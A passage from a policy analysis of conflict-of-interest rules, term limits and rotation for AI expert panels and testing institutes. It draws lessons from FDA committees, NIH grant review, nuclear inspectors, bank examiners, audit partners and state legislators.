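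The resolution also does not mention renewal, staggered terms or a separate limit for the co-chairs. If the UN kept the same proportion of experienced people in 2029 as the IPCC did in 2018, 19 of the 40 members would stay and 21 would be new. But another Secretary-General could instead recommend 40 newcomers, and the panel would lose everyone who had learned how to write its reports.

Governments can change the rules sooner. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that begins in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel. It could use the review to introduce staggered terms and published declarations. The review could also make panel members more cautious, because governments that dislike the annual report due in May 2027 will have a chance to weaken or close the panel soon afterwards.

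## Drug committees and grant panels: what is lost by excluding interested experts

The EU bars employees of AI companies from its scientific panel, while the UN has given seats on its panel to four such employees. Both panels are too new to show which choice leads to better judgments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same choice for decades, and its expert committees vote on the record, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without company ties. Researchers have also estimated how much a grant panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, would lose by ignoring the knowledge of reviewers close to the work.

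### How the FDA fills its committees

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, which advise it on matters such as whether to approve a new drug. The agency makes the final decision but usually follows their advice. Joseph Daval, a lawyer, found that the agency's decisions agreed with 86% of the committees' votes a year later, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. After a negative vote, the agency declined to approve the drug 67% of the time.

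*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes who sits on the committees. Most members serve part-time for terms of up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting when it needs a particular specialist. The two committees that review opioids each have 11 core voting seats, including one for a consumer representative. A drug industry representative may join the discussion but cannot vote, and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules because the job is to speak for the industry.

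In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed, to reduce perceived influence. These representatives had no vote, and their loyalties were easier to see than those of other members. The law requires an industry representative on committees that review new drugs, so the FDA cannot remove them all.

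People appointed to broaden a committee can have less visible ties to industry. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these ties changed votes. Representatives often did not mention the groups at meetings. The FDA's disclosure form covers such ties under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form.

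An AI body that reserves seats for civil society could have the same problem if it asks only about a member's own income. It should also ask who funds the member's organisation.

### Conflict screening and waivers

Before each meeting, members report investments, jobs, contracts and grants linked to the topic, including those of their spouse and dependent children. FDA staff rely only on these reports. If they find a financial conflict, they can recuse the member or seek a waiver. A waiver requires a finding that the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or that the need for the member outweighs the potential conflict.

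In January 2025, a member of an FDA drug committee took part in a meeting on an injection for leg pain while owning between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA considered the member's expertise necessary and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding real estate.

Between June 2018 and September 2024, the FDA issued 2,566 invitations to members for 107 drug committee meetings, not counting those on opioids, according to GAO. These invitations led to 123 recusals (4.8%) and 51 waivers (2.0%). The cancer committee had the most of both, with 57 recusals and 24 waivers among 673 invitations. The FDA could therefore usually do without members who had conflicts, although the figures exclude anyone it never invited because it expected a conflict.

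In 2007 Congress set a cap on waivers that became tighter each year, and a 2012 law removed it. Waivers stayed rare afterwards, going to between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants a year from 2015 to 2024. The 2012 law also required the FDA to publish guidance on how it reviews members' financial interests. In 2019 the agency withdrew its old guidance, which set out a ten-step procedure, and it had not published a replacement by March 2026. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance and publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed.

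The FDA must publish each conflict-of-interest waiver at least 15 days before the meeting and disclose the type and size of the interest. It does not publish "appearance authorizations", which allow members to take part despite looser ties that could make people doubt their impartiality. It granted 123 of these between the 2018 and 2024 financial years. Outsiders can therefore see some of the exceptions but not the reasoning that separates an acceptable conflict from a disqualifying one. The European Commission need not publish its reasoning about members of the EU's scientific panel either.

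Conflict rules also matter less if the agency stops using its committees. Daval found that committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to eight in 2021. In the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a colleague of Daval's said the current administration had cancelled nearly all the meetings and instead convened ad hoc panels with "apparent intellectual conflicts of interest." The FDA held five meetings of what it calls expert panels in 2025, and its officials say the law on advisory committees does not apply to them.

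Conflicts of interest became an issue again in July 2026, when an FDA panel met to consider peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with supporters of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel included experts who promote the products (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel narrowly backed broader use of four peptides, despite little solid evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). In such a close vote, two or three members with a stake in the result could decide it. In September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new scientific members and consumer representatives.

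### How members with company ties vote

In the best-known study of these votes, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. She used logit models to estimate how the odds of a vote for the sponsor (the company seeking approval) vary with a member's financial ties when other factors are held constant.

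An odds ratio of 1 means that a tie makes no difference. The last two columns below are calculated from the published odds ratios and p-values.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor, if a member without ties has a 50% chance | Approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% | 0.8 to 1.8 |
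| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% | 1.6 to 15 |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Milbank Quarterly, 2016) found that committee members with financial ties only to the sponsor were more likely to support it, especially if they sat on one of its advisory boards. Owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it was also associated with more support. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties, and those who took speaking or similar fees from both were less likely to support the sponsor.

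The interval for members with ties to both sides includes 1.49, so the study does not firmly show that they were less biased than members tied only to the sponsor. The study also cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, in which case they would have voted for it anyway.

Other studies found weaker or mixed effects:

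- Public Citizen, a consumer group, examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. It found only a weak relationship between some conflicts and votes, and excluding the members concerned would not have changed any outcome, Pink Sheet reported.
- Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained votes better than conflicts did.
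- At a review of three cancer drugs, members with waivers voted to keep the disputed uses on the market more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for the others. Without their votes, one of the six results would have been different, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

Financial ties seem to have a modest effect on the average vote, but a few kinds seem to have a much larger one. At a conference that AJMC covered, Kanter said that people should neither dismiss conflicts of interest nor treat every tie as a scandal.

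### Ties to one developer or to several

This distinction matters for AI because many experienced testers have worked with more than one developer. An evaluator who has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has less reason to favour any one of them than someone who advises only OpenAI has to favour OpenAI. A rule that counted ties would treat the evaluator as more conflicted, but Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the exclusive adviser is the greater concern.

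The comparison with drug committees works best for a decision about one AI model. When a drug committee votes on a product, the maker's competitors often gain from a refusal, so members' ties to the maker and to its competitors may roughly cancel out. But many AI decisions, such as whether to require outside testing before release, affect all developers in the same direction, so a consultant to five developers may find that all five want the same answer. Outside evaluators have a different interest, because a testing requirement would bring them business.

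A technical body could therefore let people with ties to several developers judge individual models but be stricter when it writes general rules.

### What close reviewers know

Experts can also be biased without a financial tie, because they tend to think that their own speciality matters. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, part of an older review of the FDA's committees, calls this "intellectual bias" and treats it separately from financial conflicts. It is hard to remove from a committee because the people who have it are usually the ones who know the speciality best.

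Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found a way to estimate the two effects separately at the NIH. Scientists there sit on committees that score one another's grant applications. Each committee has a core of "permanent" members, usually between 15 and 30, whose terms last four years. Another 10 to 20 temporary reviewers join when the committee needs them. The fullest account of the method is in a draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which used 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The analysis had three steps:

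1. Li estimated the quality of each application, including the rejected ones, from papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review. These papers appeared too early to have benefited much from the grant. Later citations to them served as the measure of quality.
2. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse merit with favouritism. Li compared applicants whom the same total number of reviewers had cited, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent members. Permanent and temporary members had similar research records, but permanent members handled more applications and had more influence.
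3. Li then separated a general advantage for related applicants from a better ability to tell good applications from bad ones.

In simplified form, the last step uses this equation, where Q is quality and R is the number of related permanent members:

chance of funding = a + αQ + βR + γ(R × Q)

The term β measures bias, which is how much a related permanent member raises an application's chance of funding regardless of its quality. The term γ measures expertise, which is how much such a member makes the decision depend on quality. Suppose that, with no related permanent member, a weak application has a 20% chance of funding and a strong one 30%. Adding one who brought only bias might raise the chances to 25% and 35%. Adding one who brought only expertise might change them to 15% and 35%.

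Li found that related committee members brought both bias and extra knowledge. In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, from about 21.4% to 22.1%. The correlation between the committees' decisions and quality was also more than 50% higher when a permanent member was related to the applicant. Treating these applicants like any others would have removed both the bias and the extra knowledge, and the quality of funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017) gives the loss in the published version as around 3%.

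This is a small net benefit, and the published article concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. An agency might reasonably give up 3% of quality if that made applicants trust the process more. Li pointed out that newcomers may avoid a field that looks like a closed club, an effect that citations to existing applicants' work cannot measure. Citations may also reflect the prejudices of the whole field. If so, the study would underestimate the bias.

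Reviewers can also be harsher on work closer to their own, as they were in an experiment described in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016). An AI researcher who has spent years on one way of testing models might likewise be quick to find fault with a developer's version of it.

Li's result is a good argument against excluding people because they work on the same subject, but it does little to support admitting developers' employees. The NIH already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and close colleagues from judging them, so Li measured the value of shared expertise only among reviewers without those ties. Pham-Kanter studied financial ties but did not measure whether members who had them made better decisions. We can't tell from either study whether a developer's employee would know enough to make up for the bias of being on its payroll.

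### When a larger panel of outsiders does better

A simple formula shows when knowledge is worth some bias. Suppose each member of a panel estimates how dangerous a model is, and the panel takes the average. Everyone has the same bias b, and each person also makes an independent error with standard deviation s. Averaging over n members reduces the independent errors but leaves the shared bias untouched, so the panel's expected squared error is:

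b² + s²/n

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Insiders share a bias of 0.5, but their individual errors are small, with a standard deviation (s) of 1. Outsiders have no bias but know less, so their s is 2. With nine members, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 1/9, or 0.36, for insiders and 4/9, or 0.44, for outsiders. The two groups tie at 12 members, and with 25 the outsiders have the lower error.

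| Panel size | Insiders | Outsiders without a shared bias | Outsiders with a shared bias of 0.3 | Outsiders with a shared bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The last two columns show what happens if the outsiders share a blind spot. They might all rely on the same published test results, for example, or not know how much better a model performs with good tools. The outsiders need at least 19 members to beat the insiders if the blind spot is 0.3, and no number is enough if it is 0.5.

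Mixing the two groups can work better than using either alone. If the outsiders had no blind spot, a panel of six insiders and six outsiders would have an average bias of 0.25 and an expected squared error of about 0.27, compared with 0.33 for 12 insiders or 12 outsiders. If the outsiders had a blind spot of 0.3 in the opposite direction to the insiders' bias, the mixed panel's error would fall to about 0.22. This supports Kai Zenner's view that the EU panel can include people with some industry contact, provided that enough members have none. But these figures depend on every member having equal weight. If the outsiders defer to the insiders, the panel's bias will be close to the insiders' 0.5.

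The relevant n is the number of people who form a judgment, which may be far smaller than the number of seats. The EU's panel has 60 members, but at most three are allowed to read the documents a developer supplies for a task. In a group of three, the expected squared error is 0.58 for insiders and 1.33 for outsiders. Excluding insiders therefore reduces accuracy most in the small groups that do the detailed work, and a large panel that votes on their findings can have stricter rules.

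The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates of danger as equally bad. If missing a dangerous model would do much more harm than delaying a safe one, a bias towards leniency is more harmful than the table suggests, and the case for including insiders is weaker.

### Exclusion, recusal or disclosure

Excluding interested experts protects a panel's reputation best, but it removes them from every decision, including the many that do not affect the company they have ties to. Recusal removes them only from decisions where the conflict arises. The FDA can replace a recused expert with a temporary member, whereas each recusal on the EU's panel makes an alert harder to pass.

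Disclosure allows a committee to keep an interested expert but does not remove the expert's bias. Readers can discount the views of an adviser who declares an interest, but they do not know by how much. They cannot determine from Pham-Kanter's averages whether a particular adviser voted for a drug because of the tie or because of the evidence. Disclosure is more useful for checking recusal decisions than for replacing them.

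A committee can also hear experts without giving them a vote. NICE, which judges whether medicines are good value for the UK's health service, hears expert testimony from clinical specialists, who know how doctors use a treatment in practice. The FDA's industry representative has a comparable role. If a committee uses this method carelessly, it can give interested parties too much influence. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, for example, criticises NICE for letting companies attend the committee meetings about their own products. A panel can reduce this risk by questioning witnesses in an open session and then discussing their answers without them.

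Unlike medicine, frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so recusal may take a member out of much of a panel's work, as it would have for Matt Clifford at ARIA. The pool of replacements is also small. Li's data included almost 19,000 NIH reviewers, while few people have tested frontier models for dangerous abilities.

Equity is probably the biggest difference. An early employee of a developer may own shares worth many times the $50,000 in the FDA's example, and those shares may make up most of the employee's wealth. Such an interest would be hard to call insubstantial under the FDA's test. The model behind Li's study also suggests that if a reviewer's bias is too large, the committee can learn nothing from the reviewer's advice and should ignore it, however much the reviewer knows.

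Some of the most worrying ties add nothing to a member's expertise. A tester needs access to models but not shares in the company that makes them. A sensible rule for AI bodies would ban voting members from holding equity in developers or advising just one of them, but would allow past research contracts with several. Former employees who have sold their shares could vote, except on their old employer's models for a year or two. Current employees could appear as witnesses. The EU's rules on its scientific panel are stricter about employment but do not specifically ban shareholdings, which may be the more serious conflict.

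Some former employees could not comply with such a rule because shares in a private company can be hard to sell. A panel that badly needed one of them could grant a waiver for a single task and publish its reasons, as the FDA does.

To find out whether such rules work, AI bodies would have to record each member's votes and interests. Pham-Kanter could do her study only because the FDA recorded each member's vote and many of their interests. The NIH destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, so Li had to work with the committees' final scores. But public voting may discourage criticism. Sean Tunis, a former official who worked with a similar committee for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, recalled at the conference that experts would share doubts about a drug in private but hardly any would do so at a microphone. AI panels could record votes by name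 and publish them after a delay, when members have less to fear from a developer and later events have begun to show who was right.

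## Term limits and rotation for inspectors, auditors and legislators

Conflict-of-interest rules determine who may judge a company. Because familiarity can lead to leniency, term limits and rotation also restrict how long the same person may do so. Researchers and auditors have studied such rules for nuclear inspectors, bank examiners, financial auditors and legislators. The first three check what companies do, as AI testers do. Legislators have a different job, but their term limits show who gains influence when a body loses its experienced members.

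### Nuclear inspectors

In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors full-time at nuclear plants. Until then, inspectors had travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their working time at plants, much of it reading records. These "resident inspectors" could watch the work itself, but Congress worried that daily contact with a plant's staff would make them lose their objectivity. The NRC limited each inspector to three years at one site and has changed the limit five times since.

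| Year | Limit at one site | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Fear of lost objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors; no sign that objectivity had suffered |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Cost of moving; risk of losing experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for other offices |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
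| 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's top manager, is the source for the history up to 1988. The NRC expected to save $1.75 million by suspending the five-year rule for two years, and it then kept the longer limit because of "the realities of the budget situation" (Hoyle, 1998, *Staff Requirements*). The ten-year limit appears in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Each time the NRC relaxed the rule, it did so mainly to save money or keep inspectors, and it had no new evidence about how long someone can stay at a plant and remain objective.

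GAO's 1983 audit, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, gives the best account of the expertise lost through short tours. Inspectors told GAO that they needed one to two years to know a plant thoroughly, because plants differ in design and in how their owners run them. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had noted early on, which led them to deeper problems. If learning a plant takes eighteen months, an inspector is fully proficient for half of a three-year tour, 70% of a five-year tour, 79% of a seven-year tour and 85% of a ten-year tour. Lengthening the limit from three years to five therefore adds much more expertise than lengthening it from seven to ten.

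GAO also warned that forced moves would cause inspectors to leave. Moving cost inspectors an average of about $7,700 in expenses that the government did not reimburse. When the NRC began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, 17% of its reactor operations inspectors left in a year, up from 3.5% the year before. GAO recommended encouraging moves without requiring them, and the NRC followed this advice for four years before returning to a five-year limit.

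### Experience and vacancies at the plants

The NRC has tracked how long its inspectors have been at their current sites. Callan gives the figures for 1994 and 1997, and the NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics* gives the later ones.

| Date | Limit | Average time at site, residents | Average time at site, senior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | 5 years | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| November 1997 | 5 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
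| November 2007 | 7 years | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
| November 2012 | 7 years | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |

If every inspector served a full tour and start dates were evenly spread, the average time served at any moment would be half the limit, or 2.5 years under the five-year rule. The 1997 average for residents was far lower, so many of them were probably leaving long before they reached the limit. In the 1997 financial year, 39 of about 175 inspectors left the programme. Of those, 17 left the agency altogether, compared with four in the 1994 financial year.

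Between 2007 and 2012 the average rose again, although the limit did not change. Annual turnover among residents fell from 46% to 13%, which the NRC attributed to the economy and its own efforts to keep people. Most of the 33 residents who left their posts in 2007 had stayed in the agency rather than gone to industry, with 13 promoted to senior resident and 13 moved to other jobs. Pay, promotion and the job market seem to have affected experience at least as much as the tour limit did.

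The seven-year limit also cannot by itself explain why more inspector posts were vacant in 2025 than in 2012, since it applied in 2012 and for most of 2025. In 2012, every site had qualified permanent inspectors at least 90% of the time. In 2025, seven resident offices fell below 90%, according to Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, though staffing had improved on previous years. The limit may still have put applicants off. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, voted for a ten-year limit for this reason, noting that the old rule made inspectors and their families move at least every seven years. The NRC also opened the job to people with physical science backgrounds and let inspectors work remotely for up to three years after a tour, so it will be hard to tell what the longer limit achieved.

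### Did long-serving inspectors go easy?

The NRC has much better data on staffing than on objectivity. At the time of GAO's review, supervisors looked for patterns in an inspector's conduct, such as accepting the company's information without checking it or repeatedly using language that defended or attacked the company. GAO noted that the agency had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, but had limited means of testing for it.

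More recently, the NRC asked other agencies about their practice, and its *Benchmarking* reports that none was concerned about objectivity. The closest match, a safety board with ten resident inspectors at defence nuclear sites, dropped its guidance on tour length in 2022 because it considered filling the posts more important. These are the opinions of agencies that were struggling to recruit and would have found a different answer inconvenient. The NRC's annual scorecard does include a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which the NRC rated red for 2025, blaming the government shutdown. Judging by its title, the measure tracks whether inspectors spend time at other plants. A better test of objectivity would compare the faults that new and long-serving inspectors find at the same plant.

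Two investigations by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reveal gaps in the agency's seven-year limit on an inspector's tour at a plant. In one case, an inspector finished a tour, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the plant's owner, and then became resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The investigators found no breach of policy, but they found the guidance inconsistent because the agency had kept the limit while allowing, since 2024, repeat tours at the same plant with no break between them. The limit applied to each posting separately, although the concern about objectivity covers all the time an official spends dealing with a company.

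The other case involved senior managers, who met privately with industry representatives in August 2019. The representatives asked the NRC to halt its experiments on a type of electrical fire hazard, and a manager stopped the experiments the same day. The agency later ran essentially the same experiments, and the repetition cost about $377,000. Rotating plant inspectors would not have prevented this.

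Inspectors can also get a fresh view without leaving a plant permanently. Most of the 21 residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of short assignments elsewhere. One pointed out that inspectors need to compare a plant with others to judge whether it is clean. At fuel facilities, NRC (2026) now requires residents to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and normally has a new resident work alongside the outgoing one for about three months.

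The agency's office-based project managers, who handle a plant's licensing, are a closer match for AI testers than residents are. In 1997 they were expected to stay with one plant for three to five years. They could then take on another plant without moving house, whereas residents had to move, which made rotation very unpopular with them.

### Banks with two examiners

US banking offers a cleaner experiment, because the law makes different examiners take turns at the same bank. State and federal supervisors alternate in examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and give the same kind of rating, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this arrangement in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Their main sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American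 Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

The study compares state and federal ratings of the same bank, so differences between them can't be explained by one supervisor examining worse banks. Because the law fixed the schedule, supervisors also could not choose to examine a bank when it was in trouble.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks nearly twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and banks repaid less of the government assistance they had received, so the leniency probably did harm.

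Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap between the supervisors to the weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Their explanation changed during the research. In a working paper two years earlier, they wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. The gap is therefore much better established than the reason for it.

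The two supervisors were separate organisations, so the study does not measure the effect of rotating staff within one agency, though it suggests that a new examiner from the same office may be as lenient as the old one. Alternating between supervisors also revealed that leniency. If the British and American testing institutes took turns leading the assessment of each developer's models, using the same tests and thresholds, a persistent gap between their results would suggest that one was too lenient or the other too harsh.

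### Does the prospect of a job make officials lenient?

Two rival accounts describe how the prospect of industry jobs affects regulators. In the "quid pro quo" account, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. In the "schooling" account, companies hire former officials for their knowledge of the rules, which is most valuable when enforcement is strict. Officials who want those jobs therefore have a reason to be demanding and to show skill in difficult cases.

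In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested these accounts with the published CVs of federal and state bank regulators. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was intense. This fits the schooling account better than the idea that leniency wins regulators jobs, which predicts more departures when enforcement is weak. More also left during booms, and regulators' stays in government had become shorter over time, especially among the better educated. A testing institute should expect the same difficulty keeping staff when the AI industry is booming.

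This evidence comes from flows of workers between whole sectors, so it cannot show whether a particular examiner was kind to the particular bank that later hired them. Studies that follow individuals have more mixed results:

- deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator through 284 civil cases. Overall, the prospect of a private-sector career went with tougher enforcement, but in some settings there were signs of leniency.
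- Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Compared with other agencies' ratings, the analysts' ratings of their future employers were inflated before the move. Their ratings of other companies were not.
- Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other likely employers.

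These findings are compatible, because an official can build a general reputation for toughness and still be generous to the few organisations they would most like to join. A bank examiner deals with many banks and will never work for most of them, whereas a frontier model tester deals with only a handful of developers, each a likely employer. The more worrying results on analysts and patent examiners are therefore probably the better guide to how testers will behave.

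### Audit partners

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so many countries require the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after some years, while the audit firm keeps the client. In the United States, the lead partner must step down after five years and stay away from that client for another five.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, examined a similar five-year rule in China. Most researchers see only a company's final accounts, but the Chinese records also included audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to the figures before publication. They compared how often auditors made adjustments at different points in a partner's time with a client.

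Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The first-year increase would be expected if new partners notice errors that their predecessors had stopped seeing or let pass. The last-year increase, which comes before the new partner arrives, more likely occurs because departing partners clear up problems when they know a colleague is about to look through their work.

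More adjustments could in principle mean that companies made more mistakes, but there is no obvious reason they would do so just before and just after their auditor changes. A greater limitation is that the benefit appeared only around the handover, so the study gives no reason to think the rule improved audits in the middle years.

Later studies of American companies were less encouraging about rotation. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used the US audit regulator's data on a large number of listed companies. It found no evidence that audit quality declined as a partner's tenure grew, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Audits took more hours early in a partner's tenure, so handovers did require extra work. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found no change in how often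 accounts contained misstatements, but some evidence that companies discovered and announced more past errors after a new partner arrived.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different errors. The Chinese data included errors that auditors fixed before publication, while research on published accounts mainly covers errors they missed. American audit firms also seem to prepare carefully for a change of partner, which would make the change less disruptive but also less of a fresh look. Together, the studies suggest that changing the lead partner sometimes uncovers problems and rarely does much damage if the firm plans for it.

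### State legislators

Between 1990 and 2000, 21 US states adopted term limits for their legislators. Courts or legislatures later removed them in six of those states, and North Dakota's voters added a new limit in 2022. The limits mostly range from six to twelve years. Researchers can compare states with and without limits, and also follow each state over time. The comparison is imperfect because states did not adopt limits at random. Most of the states that adopted them let citizens put laws directly on the ballot.

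Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all 50 states and found that term limits had virtually no effect on the demographic background or ideology of those elected, although supporters had hoped for a different kind of politician. Legislators with term limits paid less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns. Influence shifted from party leaders and committee chairs to governors and state agencies.

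Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) also found that legislatures with term limits made smaller changes to governors' proposed budgets. A committee chair with two years' experience has much less expertise to draw on than a governor with a permanent budget office.

Researchers disagree more about how term limits affect lobbyists. In *Implementing Term Limits*, Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson (2017) found that inexperienced members in Michigan, which then allowed only six years in its lower house, relied more on lobbyists for information. Mooney, who studied lobbying for a joint project of several universities and legislators' organisations, found that lobbyists had to work harder to get to know a constant stream of new members, and saw no clear gain in lobbyists' overall influence. These findings could both be right, because turnover destroys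 the friendships some lobbyists relied on but also creates a demand for expertise that well-funded groups can meet. Evidence on legislative staff is mixed too. Long-serving staff can become more important when members know less, but in some states experienced staff left as well.

Term limits also change how people behave before they leave office. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, found that legislators who could not run again sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. Members of a technical panel don't face voters, but those in a final, unpaid term may also have little reason to read a long evaluation report. Single, non-renewable terms have this drawback, although they help independence.

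### Leaving, changing company and changing the lead

People often use "rotation" for three different measures, whose costs differ a great deal:

| Measure | What changes | What the body keeps | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the body | The person gives up the seat or job | Files, and whatever colleagues remember | State legislators |
| Changing company | The person stays but oversees a different company | General skill and knowledge of past cases | Nuclear inspectors and project managers |
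| Changing the lead | Someone else directs the work on a company and signs the result | The whole team, including the former lead if they stay on it | Audit partners |

At a testing institute with 20 specialists, a three-year limit on employment would force out about seven a year if nobody left early. Many would probably go to the developers, and the institute would have to replace them from the same small pool. The limit may also be unnecessary. The UK institute's former chief scientist stayed a little over two years, so a limit might seldom affect the people at the top but still put off applicants who wanted a career there.

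Rotating testers between companies is feasible even with only five developers. The institute could move one tester from each group of four every six months, so that everyone changed developer after two years and each group always kept three people who knew the company. Nobody would have to move house, and testers would see how several developers handle the same risk, much as the nuclear inspectors wanted to see other plants. After each move, the tester would need some time to learn the new company's tools and get to know its staff. Developers might worry about their secrets, although the tester would still work for the government and owe them the same confidentiality.

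The institute would need to count all of a tester's dealings with a developer, including desk work and joint research, or it would repeat the NRC's mistake of limiting each posting separately. Even then, reassignment has a limited effect in such a concentrated industry. It weakens friendships with one company's staff, but a tester who comes to share the outlook of AI developers in general will keep that outlook at the next company. After six years, the tester would have worked on three of the five companies most likely to offer them a job, so the institute would still need rules on recusal and later employment.

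Changing the lead is the easiest of these measures to introduce, since it needs only a second person able to run the evaluation. The institute could appoint a new lead for every major model, or at least every two years, and keep the previous one on the team for a few months. It could also copy the part of the Chinese result that does not depend on a newcomer's perspective, by having a colleague from another developer's group rerun a sample of the lead's tests before each handover. Leads who expected this check would have a reason to deal with awkward findings before they handed over the work.

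## When a whole advisory committee is replaced at once

Term limits and rotation change a body's membership gradually. Governments sometimes replace many or all members at once, and say that this will make the advice more independent. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees. In 2025 the US health secretary removed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines.

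The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to both cases. It requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view its members represent and in the functions it performs. Under federal regulations, a committee that needs technical expertise should include people with relevant experience, and agencies should search widely for candidates. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), the main ruling on the vaccine committee, sets out these rules. The Act doesn't define a fair balance or protect members from dismissal.

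### The EPA's ban on grant holders

Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, issued his directive on 31 October 2017. It covered all 22 of the agency's scientific advisory committees and excluded anyone who led or co-led research under a current EPA grant or benefited substantially from one. Agri-Pulse (2017) reported that the ban did not apply to state, tribal or local agencies that received grants.

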